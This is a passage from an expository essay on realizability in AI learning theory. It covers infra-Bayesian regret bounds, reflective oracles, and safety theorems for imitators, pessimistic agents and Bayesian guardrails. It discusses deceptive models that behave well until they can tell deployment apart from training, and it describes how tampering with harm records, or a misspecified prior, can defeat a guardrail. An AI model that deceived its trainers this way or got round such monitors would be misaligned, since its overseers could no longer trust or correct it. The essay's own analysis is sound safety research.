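A regret bound guarantees a learner with all five models a long-run average of at least 0.7 baskets per trip, because the bound applies to every true model and the strongest true one gives 0.7. The first two models would guarantee more, but they are false, so their guarantees don't apply. The hall actually averages 0.85, and the learner's guarantee is 0.15 lower because it has no model of the guests.

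The last row is true of every possible house, so designers can always include a true model, but they need one strong enough to be useful. Kosoy hopes that the world has some simple regularities that an agent can learn and exploit with little computation. This is far more plausible than assuming that the agent's memory can hold a complete description of the world, but it is still an assumption about the world, so no theorem about learning can establish it.

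Appel and Kosoy prove their regret bound for episodes using the fact that a model can omit details that don't affect the plan without weakening the guarantee. They show that the agent can replace any model in their class with a much vaguer one that specifies a single action for each state at each step. The replacement sets a minimum for the expected sum of the reward and a score for the next state when the agent takes that action, and it doesn't constrain the results of other actions. If the original model is true, so is the replacement, and an agent with low regret against the replacement also has low regret against the original.

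The condition can also be stricter than it looks, because a model has to hold after every history. A single morning when a delivery fills the hall makes "at least 0.7" false, even if the model is right for the next ten years. Irreversible damage is a bigger problem, because the models in this framework place the same constraints on every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. If the robot can permanently break the washing machine in its first week, a true model has to allow for a week without any deliveries, whatever the robot does, so its maximin value is zero. The new bounds therefore don't help with traps, because an environment with a sufficiently bad trap has no true model worth learning.

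### Wasting good luck

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees available for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might be a step towards better ones. His main examples show what an agent can do when the world provides more than a true model guarantees.

One of them reuses the agent that takes the worse of two actions, Y, for as long as the bits it observes alternate strictly between 0 and 1. Y incurs a loss of 1, and the other action incurs none. In this version, each 1 the agent observes adds a loss of 10, whichever action it takes.

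If the agent's class consists of set-valued bandits, this foolish policy has low regret against every model in the class. Under a model that limits the probability of a 1 to less than 0.99, the alternation soon breaks. A model that allows a higher probability also allows a stream of almost all 1s, on which the agent would lose at least 9.9 per step. On the alternating sequence it would lose only 6 per step, 5 from the bits and 1 from the foolish action. The stream of 1s is therefore the worst case, and the loss from acting foolishly on the alternating sequence doesn't add to the agent's regret. If the world really does alternate, the agent takes action Y forever, losing 1 per step by doing so, and still has a good regret bound.

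A richer class can exclude this behaviour. Matolcsi's next sequence has a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 elsewhere. No model with finitely many states describes this sequence exactly. But it fits a simple set-valued model, which requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and allows either bit at the others.

| Worst cases under this model | Cost of the bits per step | Cost of Y per step | Total |
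|---|---|---|---|
| Every unrestricted bit is 1 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| The square-free sequence, if it triggers Y | 6.08 | 1 | 7.08 |

An agent that responds to the square-free sequence by taking Y has a worst case of at least 7.08, when it could have had 6.67. Its regret grows by at least 0.41 per step, so a good regret bound against this model rules out that response. An ordinary learner whose class contained only exact models with finitely many states would have no such guarantee.

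The two examples suggest that a regret bound lets an agent waste any reward the world provides beyond what the strongest true model guarantees. With the square-free sequence, this excess is 0.59 per step, which is less than the agent loses by choosing Y, so it can't keep making that mistake without violating the bound. With the alternating sequence and only bandit models, the excess is at least 4.9 per step. To rule out a particular mistake, designers need a true model that guarantees enough reward to make the excess smaller than the loss from that mistake.

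Kosoy's theory is sometimes criticized as too pessimistic. Appel and Kosoy point out that a low-regret agent does take advantage of a friendly environment, since its average reward will roughly match or exceed the highest maximin value among the true models. The guarantee is therefore better when the hypothesis class includes a true model that describes the friendliness. The criticism is still partly right, because without such a model the agent may do well, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

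Matolcsi also adapts the Morse code example to show that an agent with a contrived prior can still act on one false promise after another, because the only hypotheses that explain the messages are those in which the promises must come true. He thinks that a simplicity prior over set-valued models might prevent this, but that such a prior might help an ordinary Bayesian agent just as much.

### The hot stove

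Matolcsi's best-known example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One morning the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. Because none of its models explains this good luck, which is worth more to it than an unburned hand, its regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

He considers adding models in which the agent's average loss from everything unrelated to the stove is at most $c$, for many values of $c$. These would explain ordinary good luck, but the average has to cover some period. If each model fixes a period, such as at least 35 good observations in every 100, then all of them are false in a world whose good and bad runs keep getting longer, much like the doubling runs of Gelb's coin. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent can't test the model in time. For example, if the stove in a model burns the agent for half its life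 and then starts turning things to gold, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned to find out whether the model is true.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as every learner must. Early chemists probably looked foolish too, and their experiments led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring, since it had already burned its hand many times, and he found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound didn't rule this out. But a natural algorithm such as UCB follows the best plan of some hypothesis that is still plausible, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis recommended it.

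This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour from particular algorithms, but it doesn't make the regret bound a safety guarantee, because the bound also allows algorithms that misbehave whenever things go unexpectedly well. Kosoy tried to exclude these with a stronger requirement, first proposing that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true model. She withdrew this proposal because a vague model and a more detailed one can both be true of the same world, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be entitled to stop testing the stove, since touching it could always have some hidden benefit.

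They also disagreed about whether a suitable class exists. Matolcsi asked for one detailed enough to account for most of an agent's good luck, yet small enough for an agent much simpler than the world. He doubted that much could be learned about this from theory, because so much depends on what counts as a realistic environment. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She argued that a version of the Solomonoff prior limited to programs with bounded running time almost works, and is intractable only because of the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. She thought some variation of the problem might avoid this obstacle. She also took the success of deep learning, in which simple algorithms perform well in many different domains, as evidence of a mathematical reason for such a prior to exist. Finally, she suggested that agents could represent hypotheses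 symbolically and reason about them without simulating them, as people seem to do.

Deep learning shows that some feasible learners can handle a very wide range of tasks. They may not do so by finding true set-valued models, and it may not be possible to write down a hypothesis class for which a regret bound would explain their success.

When Matolcsi wrote his post, Kosoy's regret bounds for bandits were unpublished, and he mentioned only that they were similar to the bounds for ordinary bandits. There are now published rates for two natural kinds of class, along with a general method for deriving more. But Matolcsi had set exact rates aside because they made no difference to his examples. His objection about wasted luck still applies, because the 2025 bounds measure regret against the same maximin value. The new theorems also take the class as given, so the search for one that is small,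 true and strong enough is unfinished.

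## Constructions that put the truth back into the class

Theorists who use set-valued hypotheses accept P1 and settle for descriptions that are true but incomplete. Others have challenged P1 by building classes that contain an exact description of a world with several equally powerful agents. They started from a problem in game theory.

### Players who learn about each other

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied people who play the same game repeatedly without knowing each other's strategies. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees everyone's past moves and always plays the best reply to her current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior has a grain of truth about the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. This happens because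 the players' opinions merge with the truth, as Blackwell and Dubins described. Their forecasts of each other become correct, so each player's best reply to her forecast is also her best reply to the strategies the others are using.

Priors that meet this condition are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example using the prisoner's dilemma. With typical payoffs, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other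 player's last move, a player who suspects that her opponent is using it might do best to offer cooperation again after both have defected. No strategy in the class does that.

Adding the missing strategy to the class doesn't solve the problem. If Alice's best reply is added to the class that Bob considers, Bob's beliefs change. His own best reply may then change too, and Alice's class may not contain the new one. Designers instead need a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes.

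Two later results suggested that no interesting class could have this property. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, in many games, four reasonable conditions can't all hold. The conditions are that the players learn to predict each other, that each has a near-best reply in the class, that the class also contains any strategy made by a simple change to one of its members, such as swapping the names of the actions, and that it contains enough deterministic strategies. Roughly, if Alice's best reply is deterministic, a simple change turns it into an opposing strategy that beats her every time. The class contains that strategy, but she fails to learn to predict it.

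Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that learning also fails if the payoffs change by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if the choices match, while Bob wins if they differ. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails look equally good. After these changes, ties have probability zero, so neither player randomizes. They then either fail to predict each other or pass up a sure win.

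### An oracle for programs that use the oracle

A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that breaks this circle. A program can ask it whether program $M$, given input $x$, prints 1 with probability greater than $p$, and $M$ may itself call the same oracle.

1. If $M$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$, the answer is yes.
2. If $M$ prints 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the answer is no.
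3. In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random.

Suppose a program prints 1 half the time, prints 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.8, but it may give either answer in between. This is why nobody can use a reflective oracle to find out whether a program halts.

The third rule also handles programs designed to contradict the oracle. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 is above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules then permit any answer.

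Matching pennies works the same way. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that know each other's code. Alice wants to match Bob, so she asks whether he plays heads with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. Bob wants to differ, so he asks whether Alice plays tails with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes.

| Answer to Alice's question | Alice plays | Bob therefore plays | Is the answer consistent? |
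|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Heads | Tails | No, Bob never plays heads |
| No | Tails | Heads | No, Bob always plays heads |
| Yes with probability 1/2 | Heads half the time | Heads half the time | Yes, Bob's chance of heads is exactly 1/2 |

Only the last row is possible, and it is the game's unique Nash equilibrium. Neither program simulates the other, so they avoid the regress that arises when agents model each other. Each player is indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle breaks the tie, so neither needs a reason to randomize.

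### What the oracle makes provable

Leike and colleagues considered the class of all environments that some program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. This class includes every computable environment, and they proved that it also includes environments containing agents that are Bayes-optimal for a prior over the class, such as the Solomonoff prior. A world with several of these agents is therefore realizable for each of them, unlike a world with two AIXIs, which lies outside AIXI's class.

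Realizability does not make such agents play well. In one of the paper's examples, Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always plays heads. Alice wins two thirds of the rounds, though Bob could win all of them by playing the opposite of her pattern. Both players' forecasts are correct. But neither knows the rules of the game, and their dogmatic priors keep them from ever trying anything else.

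The paper's main theorem therefore concerns agents that explore by Thompson sampling, the random-draw method that Leike had studied for single agents. If several such agents share any computable environment, including one whose rules they don't know, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that each agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply to the others tends to 1.

This is a strong result about agents of equal power, but it has three limits. It gives no convergence rate. It compares each agent with the best it could do from its present situation, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as playing a best reply. As Leike notes, it also does not imply cooperation, because two agents that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium too.

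The 2016 paper also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to ordinary Bayesian players in known games. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, points out that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of strategies. The 2025 paper does both. Its class contains a mixed strategy that gives some weight to every strategy in the class, and each player uses this mixed strategy to forecast each opponent. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules the players know, even if they don't know that their opponents are Bayesian.

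Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the new class because the class has too few deterministic strategies of the kind he requires. It contains a strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th program on a list would do, so no deterministic program on the list can imitate it in every round. Foster and Young's argument does not apply to it either, because the class is countable and so the payoffs cannot be perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also answer freely about programs that never halt, and its answers can shift the players' estimates enough to produce exact ties. So the theorem about the new class does not refute Foster and Young, because it does not cover their perturbed games.

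### One oracle for everybody

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that there are many reflective oracles, and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one. In effect, someone has to coordinate the design of every agent in the world.

Suppose two robots have to carry a table through either the hall or the kitchen, and succeed only if both choose the same one. Each asks its oracle whether the other will probably choose the hall, then chooses the hall if the answer is yes and the kitchen if it is no. An oracle that answers yes to both robots is consistent, and so is one that answers no to both. If the first robot uses a yes-oracle and the second a no-oracle, the first goes to the hall and the second to the kitchen. Each oracle's prediction would be right if both robots used that oracle, but it is wrong here because the other robot uses a different one.

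Robots this simple could learn from their mistake, but this isn't guaranteed in general. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. An opponent with an unknown oracle could therefore follow any strategy, and no countable class gives weight to every strategy. They concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify for humans, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is also reasonable for one agent that has to predict itself. They prove that an agent unsure of its own future strategy can have a hypothesis class that contains that strategy, which partly answers the worry that no agent can model itself.

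### Predicting oneself along with the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by removing the separation between agent and environment. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent predicts both, then uses these predictions to choose its actions.

This changes how an agent treats its copies. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs, both should defect under standard game theory, because neither player's choice affects the other's. An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence of its copy's choice. With the payoffs above, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

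The paper replaces the reflective oracle with a *reflective universal inductor*, a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that can each query the mixture's own predictions. The paper proves that such a mixture exists for every prior in a broad family, and that its forecasts converge to the truth in any universe in the class. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no arbitrary weight to programs that never halt.

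In exchange, all the agents must share a prior as well as an oracle, so Kosoy's objection is stronger here. A program must also fix how many times it will consult the inductor before it produces each bit of output, which rules out planning over an infinite future. Agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead provably converge to equilibrium only under an extra condition, and the paper shows that Solomonoff mixtures violate it. Agents that look further and further ahead, with increasing accuracy, do converge. But the equilibrium is relative to the agents' own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions they never take.

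The need for coordination may matter less for some AI systems than for people, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and those copies share a design without anyone arranging it. The paper mentions a shared base model as one source of the similarity its agents exploit. However, the theorems require a predictor that is exactly consistent about programs that consult it, and nobody has shown that training produces such a predictor.

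No computer can run these constructions as they stand. Leike and colleagues proved only that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, but there is no way to tell from them how close they are. Their program lists all possible questions and searches for tables of answers. At stage $k$, a table answers the first $k$ questions, with each answer rounded to the nearest $2^{-k}$. The program runs the relevant machines for $k$ steps to look for contradictions, extends a table that has none, and backtracks when it finds no consistent extension. At stage 10 there are already about $10^{30}$ possible tables.

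P1 still holds because it is about classes that an agent can feasibly use, but the argument for it is narrower. Agents of equal power can in principle have exact and consistent models of each other, so the regress is not a separate proof of P1. The obstacles are the amount of computation required and the need for a common oracle.

### Knowing the program without knowing its output

Another way to put the truth into the class is to state it without computing what it predicts. Suppose a lock on the hall door runs a twenty-line program that decides each day whether the door opens, and the amount of computation required doubles every day. A robot that executes a billion steps a second falls behind within two months, even if it does nothing else. The hypothesis "the door runs this program" is still short and exactly true, but the robot can't compute the program's result in time.

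Kosoy makes the same point about the whole world. If the world is computable, some hypothesis of the form "the world runs program $p$" describes it exactly, leaving only uncertainty about what $p$ does. Even "the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior" takes only a few lines to state. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about what a known program does, because it gives probability one to everything that follows from what the agent knows.

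Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of such beliefs in 2016, which they called *logical induction*. Like Appel and Kosoy's forecaster, it uses an imaginary market. The algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical statement, and the price serves as its probability. A separate process proves theorems and reveals them one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can set prices so that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

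This property implies many other good ones. Suppose the lock's program opens the door on 70% of days, and no quick rule can pick out a set of days with a different frequency. If the price of "the door opens on day $n$" stayed at 0.5 as day $n$ approached, a trader could buy every day and profit without limit. So the prices tend to 0.7, even though working out whether the door opens on day $n$ would take far longer than setting the price.

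*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes four criticisms of logical induction as a basis for agents. First, logical induction's guarantee is about beliefs, whereas a theory of agents needs guarantees about achieving goals. Second, the guarantee holds only in the limit, without useful convergence rates, and the algorithm has to learn from whatever theorems arrive, although it could learn much faster by choosing which programs to run. Third, the theory does not address how much computation the algorithm needs. Fourth, the algorithm never uses what it has learned to improve how it learns.

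The complaint about goals seems the most serious. The robot's goal is to get its laundry through the house, and assigning good long-run probabilities to statements about the lock doesn't bound the number of baskets it loses. Efficiency is also a problem, because the restriction to polynomial time applies to the traders and not to the algorithm that must keep all of them from exploiting it.

### Learning about computations by running them

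Kosoy proposes *metacognitive agents*, which have the usual actions and observations plus an internal interface for running any program and seeing its output. The agent learns about computations by running programs, much as it learns about the world by acting, and its beliefs about computations and the world can depend on each other. The robot might run the lock's program for the first forty days, notice that the door never stays shut two days in a row, and plan accordingly.

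This could also help with traps. A wrong action in the world may be irreversible, but Kosoy thinks it is reasonable to assume that running most programs does no lasting harm. An agent that survives long enough can therefore learn most facts about computations and use them to get closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour. That would ease the computational problem that traps create, though the agent still would not know which of two unfamiliar buttons is safe.

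The proposal still needs a theory of non-realizable learning. Kosoy calls the setting "inherently nonrealizable", because no computable hypothesis gives the truth about all computations. The proposal moves the mismatch between the agent's hypotheses and the truth from the physical world to mathematics, where it may be easier to handle. Much of the difficulty of agnostic learning for agents comes from actions that change the data, but running a program does not change what the program does, and the agent can run it again.

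Kosoy suggests starting from research on learning *automata*, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can run it on inputs of their choice and receive a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong hypothesis. When an agent has to predict a series of outputs, every wrong prediction is a counterexample, so the agent doesn't need a separate source of them. The number of mistakes then grows only polynomially with the number of states.

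As with the password terminal, the number of states is the wrong measure for a complex world. Kosoy instead wants bounds that grow with the length of the world's description, for a richer family of machines. Her 2023 account presents this as an open direction and gives no regret bound for a metacognitive agent.

An exact hypothesis helps a system with limited computing power only as far as the system can work out its consequences. If the robot can prove from the lock's code that the door always opens on Mondays, it can predict that the door will open on any Monday without running the program again. But if it can deduce nothing about day 1,000, it will do no better on that day than a robot that models the door only as opening on 70% of days.

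## Safety theorems that assume realizability, and guarantees that avoid modelling the world

A robot that can't predict what a door will do tomorrow can still ask its owner before going near the door. Several proposals for safe AI rely on this kind of caution, and some come with proofs. These proofs are a good test of P2, the premise that a theorem assuming realizability implies nothing about the real world, because they show which step needs the assumption.

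### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an AI that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the learner's world restarts after every episode, but theirs allows a world that never restarts, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client. The imitator needs a countable list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, with a prior weight for each, but it doesn't need a model of the world.

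At every step, the imitator ranks these policies by their current probability. It keeps each policy whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that policy and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

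| | Hall | Kitchen | Ask the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading policy 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Leading policy 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| What the robot does | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the leaders, the imitator never picks an action by itself with a higher probability than she would, so it never does by itself what she would never do. When it asks for help, she chooses the action, which adds to these probabilities. If the chance of asking is $\theta$, the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be if she acted alone. These factors multiply over the imitator's lifetime, so the proof must also show that asking becomes rare.

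Write $w$ for the prior weight of the true policy, $|A|$ for the number of actions and $\theta_t$ for the chance of asking at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues proved that

$$P(\text{the true policy is always among the leaders})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\alpha}{w},\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

Since the sum is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero. Together, these two results imply that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This safety guarantee doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which events are bad. But it improves slowly. The bound on the imitator's probability becomes a thousand times smaller only when the number of zeros after the decimal point in the demonstrator's probability grows about tenfold.

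The constants are also enormous. In a toy experiment, the imitator took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It considered about half a million policies she might be following. In 32,768 steps it asked for help about 490 times, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The sum in the theorem can't exceed the expected number of requests for help, but if all the policies started with equal weight, the theorem only limits that sum to $2\times10^{50}$.

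Both formulas depend on realizability through $1/w$. If the demonstrator follows a policy on the list, the chance that the policy's posterior probability ever falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its starting weight is at most $\delta$. A policy that isn't on the list has no starting weight, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the realizability assumption is infeasible in many settings, because any computational model of a person will differ from the actual person. They think it is plausible that if the best approximation on the list makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too.

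That may not help much if the best approximation leaves out something important. Suppose the owner leaves the stair gate open on 95% of mornings but always shuts it when her toddler is up. None of the robot's models includes the toddler. Each just assigns a fixed probability to the gate being left open, and after enough mornings this probability is near 0.95 in all the leading models. The robot therefore leaves the gate open on most of the mornings when the toddler is up, which the owner would never do. It hardly ever asks her first, because it asks only when its models disagree, and the leading models all make nearly the same prediction.

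The theorem is only an apparent counterexample to P4. It makes no assumption about the environment, but its model of the demonstrator has to include the parts of the world that influence the demonstrator. For example, the robot can't predict a person who reacts to toddlers without representing toddlers somehow.

### A dispute about deceptive models

In a 2021 forum discussion of the imitation result, two participants disagreed about whether realizability was its main weakness. One was more worried about the difference between an ideal Bayesian learner and a neural network. Training adjusts a network until it performs well, but a network might perform well for now only because doing so serves some other goal. Aligned and deceptive systems both need to plan competently, so this critic argued that their complexity differs mainly because of their goals. The intended goal is probably complicated,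 while a deceptive system can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Training that favours simple solutions would then tend to find a deceptive system.

The other participant, who was defending a related proposal, replied that this explains why systems fail when deployment differs from training. But if the real environment is drawn from the same prior as the training environments, there is no such difference, and a deceptive system can't tell when to start misbehaving. The critic thought it was probably impossible to hide the difference between training and deployment from any competitive system. The defender answered that, in that case, the weak point is realizability after all.

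The critic was not convinced at first, because giving the true model a nonzero prior seems of little use if a deceptive model has a larger one. The defender explained that the assumption is stronger than that in a Bayesian setting, because the guarantees scale with the prior probability of the truth. The critic agreed that this was the difficulty, but seriously doubted that anyone could rely on such an assumption in practice.

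The imitation theorem supports the defender. While the true policy is among the leaders, even a deceptive policy with a thousand times its weight can't make the imitator misbehave, because the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading policy gives it. The deceptive policy can only cause more requests for help. But this works only if $\alpha$ is well below $w$, and Cohen and colleagues give no general guidance on estimating $w$. If the designers overestimate it, the true policy may drop out of the leaders, leaving the deceptive ones to determine what the imitator does. A badly weighted prior can therefore break the guarantee in much the same way as a misspecified one.

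### A pessimist that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), describes a cautious agent that, unlike an imitator, pursues reward. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Because such an agent would rarely explore, it defers to a mentor when it estimates that she might earn much more than its own cautious plan would, or when all of its plans have a worst-case value of zero.

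Cohen and Hutter assumed that the agent's classes contain both the true world and the mentor's true policy. They proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its chance of asking her tends to zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened, even if nobody has thought of the event or could define it.

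The proof uses what might be called a doomsday copy of the true world. The copy behaves exactly like the original until the event $E$ happens, and from then on all rewards are zero. No evidence can distinguish the two before $E$, so their relative odds never change. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy is among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that immediately causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan or asks the mentor. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true world and $c$ the copy's weight as a fraction of it. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ first is at least

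$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If $c$ and $w$ are both one in a thousand and the designers want 99% confidence, the agent has to be 99.999999% pessimistic.

The proof assumes that the class contains the true world, which keeps that world's probability, and therefore its copy's, from falling too far. A small change to the argument removes this assumption from the safety result. Suppose every model in the class has a doomsday copy with a thousandth of its prior weight. Until $E$ happens, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed whatever the world does. The copies together therefore hold one part in 1,001 of the agent's belief, provided at least one model gives nonzero probability to what the agent has seen. A 99.95% pessimistic agent ignores less than one part in 2,000, so it must be considering at least one copy, and it will avoid causing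 $E$. A prior based on program length should provide suitable copies for any simple event, because a rule that stops all reward after $E$ adds about the same number of bits to any program.

P2 is therefore too strong if it means that no part of such a theorem holds when the true world is outside the hypothesis class. This agent avoids unprecedented events even when all its models are false. The results about its performance do require the true world to be in the class. Otherwise, the agent might earn very little reward or keep asking the mentor forever.

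The event $E$ must also be one that a program could identify from the agent's own record of actions and observations. If a cat creeps into the washing machine without the robot noticing, the record looks the same as on any other morning, so "starting the machine with a cat inside" cannot serve as $E$. The theorem protects against catastrophes that nobody has described, but only if the agent's record contains enough information to recognize them.

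Even then, the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. It would be as reluctant to cause the first cure of a disease as the first outbreak, unless the mentor did so first. The mentor may also unintentionally complete something the agent started. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time. An outside observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made them all. By the theorem, a very pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor probably will, by an ordinary coin flip. The advisor who inherits a half-built nuclear reactor could be in the same position.

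### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Yoshua Bengio has proposed using a Bayesian system to check the actions of other AIs. In his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) described a robot facing two doors, with two theories that fit all its data. Under the first theory, going left kills people and going right gets the robot cake. Under the second, going left gets it cake and going right does nothing. A robot that commits to the second theory goes left and may kill people, while one that considers both goes right. Bengio suggested rejecting any action whose probability of harm, given all the data, is above a threshold.

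An average over theories can be too low if most of them are wrong about the harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore use the most cautious theory that is still plausible. They define "plausible" by the same rule as the imitator, again with a threshold $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action,

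$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}}\ P(\text{harm}\mid\tau).$$

The bound holds because, with the stated probability, the list of plausible theories includes the true one, so the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is at least the true probability. If the class doesn't contain the true theory, that highest value may be below the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the theories in the class closest to the true one, as in Berk's theorem.

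That isn't good enough for the insured ship, because the closest model put the chance of sinking at 0.00001 instead of 0.001. A guardrail that rejects any voyage with more than a 0.0001 chance of sinking should reject every voyage. But unless $\alpha$ is smaller than about $10^{-14}$, the model with the correct chance will typically have dropped off the list after a thousand voyages, and the guardrail will approve every one.

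A smaller $\alpha$ makes the guardrail safer but also makes it block more harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues tested this on an agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps and dies in an explosion if its reward goes above a limit, so its goal conflicts with its safety. The hypothesis class contained 1,024 theories of how the rewards work, including the true one, so realizability held throughout. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the agent died often. In between, the guardrail did about as well as simply averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed to keep the agent alive when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death.

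A theory about harm and a theory about *recorded* harm make identical predictions until someone tampers with the records. After that, the evidence favours the theory about recorded harm, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough $\alpha$, both theories will probably stay on the list until the tampering starts. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

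They list the realizability assumption among their open problems. A theory that explains all the data will generally be too large to compute with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they do something risky. They hope such bounds would remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to a single correct model of everything. Kosoy and Appel, whose research programme has a different starting point, give a very similar reason for using set-valued hypotheses.

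*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the Bayesian guardrail part of a larger plan for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could help researchers and act as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio described a similar "pure scientist" that only comes up with theories to explain data in the 2023 talk. A system without goals has no motive to deceive anyone, but it can still underestimate a rare harm if all its theories do.

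### World models that leave people free

The designers of a guardrail could also write down its model of the world, or at least inspect it, instead of trusting what the guardrail has learned. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, launched its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach.

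The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, though it doesn't have to be complete, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have checked rank higher, and models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top option needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

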